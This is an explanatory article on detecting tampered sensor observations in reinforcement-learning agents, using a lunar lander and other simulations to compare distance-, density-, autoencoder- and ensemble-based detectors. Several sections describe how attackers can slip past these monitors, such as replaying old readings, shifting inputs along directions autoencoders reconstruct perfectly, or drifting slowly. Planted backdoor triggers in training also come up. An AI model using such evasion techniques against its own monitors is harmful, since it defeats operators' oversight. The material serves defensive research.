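# Detecting manipulated observations in single-agent reinforcement learning

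## The agent, its observations and the detector that checks them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have trained agents to play games, drive cars, control robots and manage energy systems. A trained agent gets information about the world only through its observations, which are the readings that sensors or software deliver at each moment. An attacker who alters these readings can steer the agent without changing its code. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the agent's observations, its environment, its rewards, its actions and its decision rule.

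A detector of manipulated observations is a second program that runs alongside the agent. It compares the agent's data with recordings of normal operation and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. Many of the techniques come from research on equipment faults and unfamiliar conditions, where nobody is trying to avoid detection, and this affects how the test results should be interpreted.

### A lander with eight readings

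The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a simple spacecraft simulation that researchers use as a test bed. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the agent's goal is to land it on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). At every step the agent receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rotation speed, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. It then takes one of four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. An episode runs from the push until the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

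The simulator gives the agent a reward after every step. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and it falls as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each step with the main engine firing subtracts 0.3. A safe landing adds 100 points at the end of the episode, and a crash subtracts 100. An episode with a total reward of at least 200 counts as a solution.

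The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compares eight detectors on this lander, used a neural network trained for 210,000 steps, which averages about 230 points. The network estimates how much reward will follow each of the four actions, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

Those estimates are a version of the value function. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from $s$ onwards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 for this lander). A craft that hangs upright and slow just above the pad has a high value, and the same craft upside down has a low one. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

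$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The equation averages the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, weighting each action $a$ by how often the policy takes it and each $s'$ by how often it follows. The states, actions, transition probabilities $p$, reward function $R$ and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

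State and observation coincide only if the agent receives every variable needed to predict the next state. The simulator has a wind option, and wind is not among the eight readings, so with the wind on, two identical observations can lead to different next states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats this partial observability as the general case. Its model adds a set of observations and a function $O(x\mid s)$, the probability of observation $x$ when the true state is $s$. Some detectors need full state access, meaning all the variables that predicting the next state requires, and they don't have it when the wind is on.

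### When somebody alters the readings

Partial observability describes a sensor with limits or noise, but not one that an attacker controls, because $O$ fixes the probability of each observation in advance, while an attacker can choose whichever false reading does the most harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds the attacker to the model. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process, the environment is in state $s$ but the agent receives $\nu(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$, and the environment moves on from the true $s$. Suppose the lander is at height 0.5 and the altered reading is 0.8. The policy leaves the main engine off, as it should at 0.8, and the craft keeps falling from 0.5.

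In state $s$, the attacker may only use false readings from a set $B(s)$. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could show the agent anything. In the experiments, $B(s)$ allowed each reading to change by at most a small amount. For Atari games that amount was 1/255 of the brightness range, or one grey level per pixel. In 2020, changes this small lowered an ordinary agent's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

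Finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so attackers can use reinforcement learning too. Zhang and colleagues also gave a three-state example in which a policy that is optimal with true readings has a value of 0 under attack, while a policy that acts at random has a value of 50 out of a possible 100. In that example, no single policy is best in every state.

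Their analysis assumes that $\nu$ depends only on the current state and never changes, which leaves out an attacker who replays old readings or switches methods halfway. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argued that it is unrealistic for experiments to let an attacker both overwrite observations and use the internals of the agent's network to compute the most harmful change. This objection applies more to those experiments than to the model, because $\nu(s)$ can also describe an attacker who can only add a constant to one height reading.

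### Each action changes the next observation

Attacks of this sort came from image classification, where mislabelling one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In a control loop, a mistake can change later observations. One false tilt reading makes the policy fire a side engine, the craft starts to rotate, and the next observation is unusual even if the sensor is now accurate. The policy then acts in states that its training hardly covered. Müller and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because the shelf has moved, causing products to fall, block the way and damage the robot.

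A bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 gives an idea of how far errors can spread. The value that an attacker can take away is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\cdot D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward in absolute size and $D$ is the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed false reading can cause. The square in the denominator is there because a changed action alters which states follow, and each of those brings rewards of its own. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ comes to about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, whereas no policy can lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in any case. So the bound promises something only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

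A detector can also use the loop, because the last observation and the last action restrict what can come next. A height of 0.9 is an ordinary reading, but not one step after a height of 0.4. However, the loop also makes tampering hard to separate from its consequences. If false readings send the lander into a spin and then stop, the true readings from the spin still look nothing like clean data, so the alarm continues even though the sensors now work correctly.

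### Four causes of an odd observation

An odd height reading on the lander can have causes other than an attack. The sensor may be faulty, for instance because it has slipped out of calibration. Sensor faults tend to persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes the same error in frame after frame. The sensor may also be right but the situation unfamiliar, such as when gravity is stronger than in training and the craft falls faster than it did then. The paper calls a change in the observation alone a sensory anomaly, and a change in how the environment works a semantic anomaly.

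The two remaining causes involve intent. In a deliberate perturbation, someone adds 0.3 to the height so that the engine fires too late. With a planted trigger, someone tampered with training so that the policy misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a defence against triggers, uses a patch of 3 by 3 random pixels in a corner of a game screen. The patch would have little effect on a network whose training had not been tampered with.

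Detectors seldom identify the cause of an alarm. A height reading that is 0.3 too high is the same number whether a worn part or an intruder caused it, so a program that looks only at that number must treat both alike. Most detectors also learn only from clean data, so they have no examples of the four causes and measure only how far an observation is from normal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented this as a strength in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where one score flagged random noise, computed perturbations and frames from the wrong video game. An operator who sees that score rise knows that something is wrong, but not which of the three caused it.

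Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, complained that most detectors proposed for industrial plants could not separate attacks from faults. The best recent figures come from a simulated oilfield with 15 instruments. No learning agent controls the oilfield, but the task of inferring a cause from sensor records is the same. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, gave their program labelled examples of faults, weather effects and attacks, which is an unusual advantage. The program detected attacks after a median of 1.7 hours. It identified the cause correctly for only 42% of them at the moment of the alarm, and for 73% six hours later. Waiting longer would not eliminate all the errors, because the simulation made some single-sensor faults and some single-sensor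 attacks statistically alike. Attacks that kept the readings consistent with the physics of the plant set off an alarm in 45% of episodes, and the program almost never identified them as attacks.

The right response to an incorrect observation depends on its cause. An operator would send a technician to repair a worn sensor but would disconnect a compromised one from the network. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that the wrong corrective action can make the damage worse.

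### From a record to a score to an alarm

A detector works from the agent's record of the observation, action, reward and next observation at each step, though few detectors use all of it. Müller and colleagues expect rewards to be missing after deployment, since someone would have to judge the agent's work to supply them. Some detectors also read signals inside the policy network, which a robot's manufacturer may refuse to expose.

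The detector outputs one anomaly score per step. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The designers fit the detector on clean data and choose a threshold on separate clean data. The detector then raises an alarm at every step whose score reaches the threshold. The score may use data only up to the observation that directly follows the step.

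Take an invented episode of ten steps in which tampering begins at step 7:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

With the threshold at 4, the alarm sounds at steps 4, 8, 9 and 10. Step 4 was clean, so the false alarm rate is one clean step in six, about 17%. The detector misses step 7, one of the four tampered steps. The detection delay, the time from the start of tampering to the next alarm, is one step. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses two tampered steps and the delay grows to two.

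The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the table, the tampered step scores higher in 21 of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a clean and a tampered step, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

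Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. A false alarm rate of 1% per step means an average of five false alarms in a clean episode of 500 steps, so it matters whether a paper counts steps or episodes. A detector with a high AUROC can also be slow to raise an alarm. In the lander comparison by Mittag and colleagues, the detector with the best average AUROC, 0.87, took an average of 272 steps to raise its alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the alterations began. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of clean recordings, and few altered steps scored above it.

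A detector's result also depends on which clean steps the altered steps are compared with, because scores often rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues measured 0.90 for one detector when they compared late, altered steps with early, clean ones, but only 0.54 when they used the same moments of an untouched twin episode. On the second, fairer comparison, the best average by November 2026 was 0.958, across six simulated environments. That figure covers faults and disturbances from a fixed list, none of which an attacker had adjusted to evade detection.

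Some tests also leave out the control loop. Mittag and colleagues altered the lander's observations in finished recordings, so it never acted on a false reading. The best detector scored 0.998 or more against added noise, zeroed readings and readings shuffled in time. The best score was 0.70 against delay, where each reading was a genuine one from a few steps earlier and so looked normal by itself.

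### What an alarm adds to a policy that withstands tampering

The main alternative to detection is to train the policy so that small changes in the observation hardly change its actions. In the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty during training. The results varied widely by task. At Pong, the agent kept its perfect score under attack. A simulated humanoid lost 8% of its reward to the strongest attack they tried, a two-legged walker lost half (from 4,912 to 2,468), and a one-legged hopper lost 60%. Later methods may have improved on these figures, but this kind of training still targets a set $B(s)$ that the designers chose, and an attacker can use observations outside it.

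A policy that lands safely under tampering also gives its operators no sign that anyone has accessed the sensors. Müller and colleagues describe a related drawback: training for robustness often teaches an agent to ignore anything irrelevant to its task, so a self-driving car on a motorway may drive past the start of a forest fire. A separate detector could alert a person to the fire. They want systems to have both a policy that copes with unfamiliar situations and a monitor that reports them.

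After an alarm, the system can switch to a more cautious policy or hand control to a human. A car can park at the roadside, and a security team can start an investigation. However, frequent false alarms wear out the people who answer them and make the system switch back and forth between policies. Some machines also have no safe way to stop, such as a lander, which falls if it cuts its engines halfway down. A fallback controller that reads the same altered height as the original policy may fire the engines just as late, so it needs either a sensor that the attacker has not reached or a way to fly without that reading.

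## Scoring an observation by how unfamiliar it is

The simplest detectors compare each new observation with clean data and score it higher the less it resembles that data. The score can be based on the observation's distance from the average of the clean data, an estimate of how densely clean data fill the region around it, or a network's error in compressing and reconstructing it.

### Distance relative to the spread of clean data

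Suppose the lander's height and downward speed are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A good policy brakes on the way down, so the lander falls fast when it is high and slowly when it is low. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. The observation (1, 1) then means the lander is higher and falling faster than average, which is common. The observation (1, −1) means it is at the same height but falling unusually slowly for that height. Both observations are equally far from the mean, and each reading is only one standard deviation from its own mean, so a check on one reading at a time would pass both.

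The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For an observation $x$, clean data with mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of variances and covariances), its square is

$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

In the example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so (1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05, and (1, −1) has 3.8/0.19 = 20. If the clean data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99. About 59% of clean observations lie further out than (1, 1), and about one in 22,000 lies further out than (1, −1).

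If an attacker adds 2 standard deviations to the height of a low, slow craft at (−1, −1), the agent receives (1, −1) and the score jumps from 1.05 to 20, which triggers the alarm. From the same starting point, the attacker can add up to 1.07 standard deviations before the score reaches the alarm threshold of 5.99, and that may be enough to delay the engine.

The formula fails if a reading never varies in the clean data, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. The lander's leg flags stay at 0 throughout the flight, so a detector fitted only on flight data would have this problem. Mittag and colleagues make $\Sigma$ invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

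### MDX: one Gaussian for each action

A single Gaussian fits the lander's observations poorly, because free fall and braking above the pad produce different clusters. In video games, the size of the covariance matrix is also a problem. A typical Atari agent receives four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the matrix would have about 400 million distinct entries. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a detector called MDX. MDX is the published form of the 2021 framework that used one score to detect noise, computed perturbations and frames from the wrong game.

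MDX first runs clean observations through the policy network and records the activations of a late layer. The network computes its action from these activations, called features, which are far fewer than the pixels. Features also make small computed perturbations easier to detect. A change of one grey level per pixel barely alters the screen, but if it changes the policy's action, it must also have changed the features.

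The detector then sorts the features by the action that the policy chose and fits a separate Gaussian to each group. A new observation $x$ with features $f(x)$ gets the distance to the nearest group as its score:

$$M(x)=\min_a\,(f(x)-\mu_a)^{\top}\Sigma_a^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_a)$$

Lee and colleagues used one Gaussian per class to check image classifiers in 2018, and MDX uses one per action. Its score is the distance to the nearest Gaussian, so the score stays low if a perturbation moves the features from the middle of the "do nothing" group to the middle of the "fire the main engine" group, even though the policy then takes the wrong action.

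Estimating $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ is harder when the supposedly clean recordings contain a few bad observations. For example, if 99 readings have mean 0 and variance 1, adding one stuck reading of 100 raises the estimated mean to 1 and the variance to about 100. A false reading of 15 then has a squared distance of 1.96, below the 95% threshold for one dimension (3.84). Without the stuck reading, its squared distance would be 225. MDX therefore has a version with a robust covariance estimate. The standard estimate of this kind, the minimum covariance determinant, computes the mean and covariance from the subset of the data that fills the smallest volume. It can tolerate contamination of nearly half the data, depending on the size of the subset.

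MDX sets its threshold by treating detection as a statistical test. If the features of a group are Gaussian and have $k$ dimensions, their squared distances follow the chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The designers choose a false alarm rate and look up the matching threshold in that distribution. At a rate of 5% per observation, the threshold is 5.99 for two dimensions, 15.5 for eight dimensions and about 566 for 512 dimensions.

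These thresholds become more sensitive to errors in the estimated variances as the number of dimensions grows. If the true variances are 11% larger than the estimates, the false alarm rate with two dimensions rises from 5% to 6.7%. With 512 dimensions, the same error raises the average clean score to about 568, so roughly half of all clean observations set off the alarm.

Another version of MDX drops the Gaussian assumption at this step and uses conformal inference, which sets the threshold from the scores of clean observations not used for fitting. With 999 such scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest. The score of a new clean observation then exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the features, provided that the new observation is interchangeable with the 999. Consecutive steps of one flight are not interchangeable, because each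 depends on the one before, so a batch of scores from a few flights holds less information than the same number of independent scores.

MDX can also run while the agent is still training. The agent's behaviour and features keep changing during training, so Gaussians fitted earlier may no longer describe normal features, and the detector has to keep refitting them on recent observations. Detection is also harder because a learning agent is supposed to reach states it has never encountered. Discarding every unfamiliar observation may remove the ones the agent most needs to learn from. If an attacker shifts the readings slowly enough, the refitted Gaussians may follow the shift. A robust estimate helps only while most of the recent observations are genuine.

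The MDX paper reports that the method works on Atari games, classical control tasks and simulated driving. A separate driving experiment provides detailed figures for the general approach of reading the policy's activations.

### Eleven detectors on one driving policy

In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained a policy to drive on a simulated highway. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The attacker knows the network and computes perturbations that force the policy to always brake, always accelerate or keep switching lanes.

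The researchers fitted eleven standard outlier detectors on the activations of the policy's two hidden layers, using 500 samples, all clean. They took one random step from each episode because neighbouring steps are not independent. Against the largest perturbations, eight detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all three attacks. Several of these eight score a sample by its distance to the nearest clean samples, without assuming a particular shape for the data. The minimum covariance determinant, the robust estimate described above, reached 0.94.

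Pintor and colleagues suspect that skewed distributions hurt the performance of the statistical methods. These methods may also have had too little data, since two layers of 256 units give 512 features, and 500 samples cannot determine a 512-dimensional covariance matrix. MDX needs enough data to estimate a matrix for each action, which is hard to get when the policy seldom takes some actions.

The team also let the detector stop the car in the emergency lane, and reported that this prevented the crashes the attacks had caused. However, they had set the threshold so that 10% of clean samples would cause a false alarm. An episode has up to 40 steps. If the steps were independent, false alarms would stop the car in 98.5% of clean 40-step episodes. Neighbouring steps are correlated, so the real share is probably lower, but a car that stops this readily would avoid many crashes even with a poor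 detector.

### Counting the clean data nearby

A Gaussian peaks at the mean, even if no clean observation occurs there. Suppose one of the lander's leg flags is 0 in half of the clean data and 1 in the other half. The mean is 0.5, so a reading of 0.5, which a working sensor could never produce, gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0.

A kernel density estimate avoids this mistake by placing a small bump on every recorded observation $x_i$ and adding the bumps up:

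$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh^k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of recordings, $k$ the number of readings, $K$ the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. The anomaly score is $-\log\hat p(x)$. With Gaussian bumps of width 0.1, the impossible flag reading of 0.5 scores 11.1, and the genuine readings 0 and 1 each score −0.7.

A very small $h$ makes the bumps so narrow that every new clean observation looks strange, and a very large one makes them so wide that the two clusters blur into one. The method also needs more data as the number of readings grows. A neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each reading's range covers 1% of the space with two readings, but only one part in 100 million with eight. Mittag and colleagues fitted their lander detectors on at most 15,000 observations, from thirty flights of up to 500 steps each. The estimate still works there to some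 extent (its average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.65 for the Mahalanobis distance) because a controlled craft visits only a small part of the eight-dimensional space. For raw camera images, designers would have to compress the observation first.

### Compressing an observation and restoring it

An autoencoder is a network that learns this compression. Its first half, the encoder $f$, turns an observation $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and its second half, the decoder $g$, produces a reconstruction of $x$ from the code. Designers train the network only on clean data and expect it to reconstruct familiar observations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they use the reconstruction error $\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$ as the anomaly score.

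Some agents already use this score to choose between policies. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) gives each policy its own autoencoder, and the policy whose autoencoder has the lowest error takes control. If every error is above its threshold, the system treats the environment as new and starts training another policy. An attacker who can alter the images could presumably trigger this.

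*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows with a simple example that the expectation behind the score can fail. In the example, all clean observations lie on the diagonal, where the two readings are equal. An autoencoder with a single number as its code learns to store the position along the diagonal. It restores (1, 1) perfectly and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), for an error of 2. But it also restores (100, 100) perfectly, although no clean observation lies near that point. The Mahalanobis distance from the earlier example would give (100, 100) a score of more than 10,000.

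They proved the general case for linear autoencoders, building on work from the 1980s. With centred data written as rows, a fully trained linear autoencoder turns an observation $x$ into $xVV^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are the main directions in which clean data vary. These columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix. Any combination of these directions, $x=cV^{\top}$, is therefore reconstructed as $cV^{\top}VV^{\top}=cV^{\top}=x$, with zero error, however large $c$ is. An attacker can move an observation any distance along these directions without raising its score.

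Networks with non-linear layers can reconstruct more complicated patterns, but Bouman and Heskes found that they also fail on image data and, in small artificial datasets, have similar regions far from the training data where reconstruction is nearly perfect. Sometimes the network also reconstructed points that lay between two clusters and belonged to neither. A very expressive autoencoder can also learn to copy any input, normal or not, if its code is about as long as the observation. A shorter code prevents plain copying, but in Bouman and Heskes's experiments, networks with short codes still reconstructed abnormal points accurately.

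One remedy is to measure how unusual the code itself is. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) does this for a simulated particle accelerator in which a learned policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A variational autoencoder compresses a beam profile of 16,000 numbers into a code of three, and is trained so that its codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If a code is too far from the centre of that distribution, control switches from the policy to a slower search method that adjusts the magnets by trial and error.

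Saxena and Scheinker tested the detector on a magnet that drifted by up to a metre, a fault that was absent from the policy's training. Central clean profiles had distances of roughly 2 to 4, and badly drifted ones roughly 5 to 6. The usual 95% threshold for a three-dimensional Gaussian is a distance of 2.8, which would have flagged many clean profiles, so the codes evidently did not follow the assumed distribution closely. (If the plotted values are squared distances, the threshold is 7.8 and would have missed the drift.) Saxena and Scheinker recommend choosing the threshold from the clean distances instead. Their detector needs only the beam profile and no access to the policy network, so it is easier to add to an existing system than MDX.

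Distances between codes also miss some abnormal observations. In the diagonal example, the encoder turns (1, −1) into 0, the most normal code, because it discards the difference that makes the observation abnormal. Reconstruction error catches this point but misses (100, 100), which the distance between codes catches. A detector that uses both scores would catch both points, though an attacker could still look for an observation that passes both tests.

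### Detecting a false reading and repairing it

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses one autoencoder to flag false observations and another to repair them. The repair is needed because an alarm alone does not keep a walking robot upright. The policy itself is unchanged, and it receives the repaired observation when there is an alarm and the original otherwise.

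Both networks are variational autoencoders with a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier observations. At each step, the encoder computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian, samples the code from it, and passes the code to the decoder. The detector learns from clean sequences to reproduce its input. It raises an alarm when the largest error on any single reading exceeds a threshold. This can catch one badly wrong sensor that an average over a humanoid's 376 readings could hide.

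The denoiser is trained to recover true observations from manipulated ones, so it needs pairs of both. Attacking a real robot to collect them could damage it, so Xiong and colleagues recorded the robot under normal conditions and computed perturbations for the stored observations afterwards. They used two attacks, one that changes the policy's action as much as possible and one that makes the policy choose actions with a low estimated value. But every training pair starts from a state that the robot reaches in normal operation. A robot under attack may already be stumbling, and the denoiser has not been trained on such states.

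The evaluation used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and two policies for each robot, one trained with the TD3 algorithm and the other with PPO. It tested the two attacks used to train the denoiser and two that were not used in training. One of the new attacks plans a harmful sequence of actions and perturbs the readings to make the policy take them. The other, called the optimal attack, comes from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives total rewards, and its last column shows the lowest reward across all four attacks with the defence on.

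| Robot and policy | No attack, defence on | Optimal attack, defence off | Optimal attack, defence on | Worst of four attacks, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 267 | 2,814 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 247 | 3,068 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 187 | 4,772 | 4,005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,174 |
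| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 833 | 3,765 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | −893 | 2,809 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | 558 | 4,574 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 585 | 5,130 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 415 | 3,630 | 1,695 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, but how much it recovered varied widely. The Walker2d policy trained with TD3 kept 85% of its normal reward under the worst attack, while the Ant policy trained with PPO kept only 19%. These attackers did not know about the defence. When other attackers also tried to fool the detector, the largest further loss was 28%.

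False alarms do little harm here because flagged observations are only repaired, and a repaired clean observation is still close to the truth. The worst detector wrongly flagged about 5% of clean observations, which would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the robot, but every policy kept at least 91% of its original reward when there was no attack. On the Hopper with PPO, under the attack that maximises the change in action, about three in ten alarms were false, and the detector missed almost no tampered observations.

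Under that same attack, the repaired readings were still wrong by 0.022 to 0.057 on average, depending on the robot and policy, when the attacker could change each reading by 0.075 to 0.15. Some of the remaining error reaches the policy and affects its actions.

Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, a method that trains the policy against a learned attacker. Under attack, their defence had the higher average reward in six of ten comparisons and the higher worst-case reward in five. These counts probably overstate its advantage, because ATLA policies are trained with PPO, while in half of the comparisons the defence protected a TD3 policy, which often earned more to begin with. When the defence protected a PPO policy, it had the higher average reward in two of five comparisons and the higher worst-case reward in one. Without an attack, it earned more than ATLA in nine of the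 ten comparisons and slightly less in the other (3,201 against 3,220 on the Hopper with PPO). It also didn't require attacking a moving robot during training.

### False observations that look ordinary

If an attacker changes only the height reading of the low, slow lander at (−1, −1), the agent sees (1, −1), which scores 20. An attacker who changes both readings can instead show the agent (1, 1), a high craft falling fast. That observation has a squared distance of 1.05, the same as the true one, so the score does not distinguish the two. The policy responds as it should to a craft with plenty of room left, but the real craft is close to the ground.

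An attacker can easily produce such an observation by replaying an old one. If the agent receives the reading from five steps ago, that reading gets the same score as when it was genuine. Neither a better density estimate nor a different threshold can help, because the false observation came from the clean distribution. If an attacker draws replacements at random from clean recordings, the false and true scores have the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.5 for any detector that judges each observation by itself. Mittag and colleagues expected this failure in their delay test.

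The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably predict whether these detectors will catch it. Changing each pixel by one grey level can push the policy's features into a region that clean screens never reach. Replacing the whole screen with an old one may change thousands of pixels by large amounts and still leave the features normal.

Memory helps only in part. When a five-step delay begins, the readings jump back by five steps, and a recurrent detector like the one in detect-and-denoise could flag the jump. After that, the readings follow one another as they did before, only late. If the policy starts to overcorrect because its information is old, the craft may begin to swing. The swinging may eventually look unusual, but by then the false readings have already affected the flight.

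The delay does leave a mismatch between readings and actions. When the main engine fires, the descent should slow at the next step, but the delayed readings show the change five steps later. A detector can only use this mismatch if its score covers the action and the next observation as well as the current one. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) extend reconstruction error with a variational autoencoder that takes the whole transition into account.

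## Self-diagnosis: warning signs inside the agent's own network

Besides choosing an action, a policy network estimates the reward that each action will bring or assigns a probability to each action, depending on its training. These numbers may look different when the network receives an observation unlike its training data, so several detectors use them as anomaly scores. MDX also uses the network's activations, but it compares them with stored activations from clean data. Self-diagnosis looks for warning signs in the calculation itself, such as conflicting estimates. This approach assumes that misleading observations produce some sign in the network.

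### Ten estimates of the same value

The lander's network outputs reward estimates for any eight readings, including impossible ones, and a single estimate doesn't show how reliable it is. Designers can roughly judge reliability by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and comparing their estimates. Training brings the estimates together where data are plentiful, but they stay apart elsewhere.

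Suppose five networks estimate the future reward for firing the main engine. For a familiar observation they output 98, 101, 99, 102 and 100, which have a mean of 100 and a variance of 2. For an unfamiliar one they output 60, 130, 95, 150 and 65. The mean is again 100, but the variance is 1,250.

Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no amount of data removes, such as gusts of wind that the lander's readings leave out. A detector should react only to epistemic uncertainty, because gusts are a normal part of a windy flight.

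Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector called UBOOD on this idea. To save computation, they used one network whose hidden layers feed ten separate outputs, called heads. In some versions each head learned from a random 70% of the data, and in others every head learned from all of it. They also tried adding the output of a random, untrained network to the heads, which helps keep the estimates apart where no data correct them. The anomaly score for an observation $x$ and an action $a$ is the variance of the $K=10$ estimates $Q_k$:

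$$U(x,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k(x,a)^2-\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k(x,a)\right)^2$$

The alarm threshold is the average score on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a Gaussian distribution, 16% of clean steps would exceed it, or about 48 steps in a flight of 300.

Dropout takes fewer resources to produce several estimates. It repeats the calculation on a single network, here 40 or 80 times, switching off a random part of the network each time. The variance of the results replaces the variance of the heads.

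The team tested both approaches in two environments. In the first, an agent learned to walk from the left room of a small grid to a goal in the right room, and the tests moved the start and the goal until they had swapped sides. In the second, a lander learned to reach a pad in the upper left of the screen, and the tests moved the pad towards the lower right. The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar samples that set off an alarm).

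With ten heads, the F1 score in the grid ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a much larger one, and on the lander it reached 0.903. With dropout, it ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 in the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on the lander. A detector that flags everything gets 0.667 if half of the samples are unfamiliar, so the ten heads were of little use against the smallest change, and dropout may have been worse on the lander than flagging everything. The dropout score also fell from one version of the grid to another, even though the agent did worse in the second. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already reported the same weakness, as dropout did not consistently give higher uncertainty in a mirrored environment.

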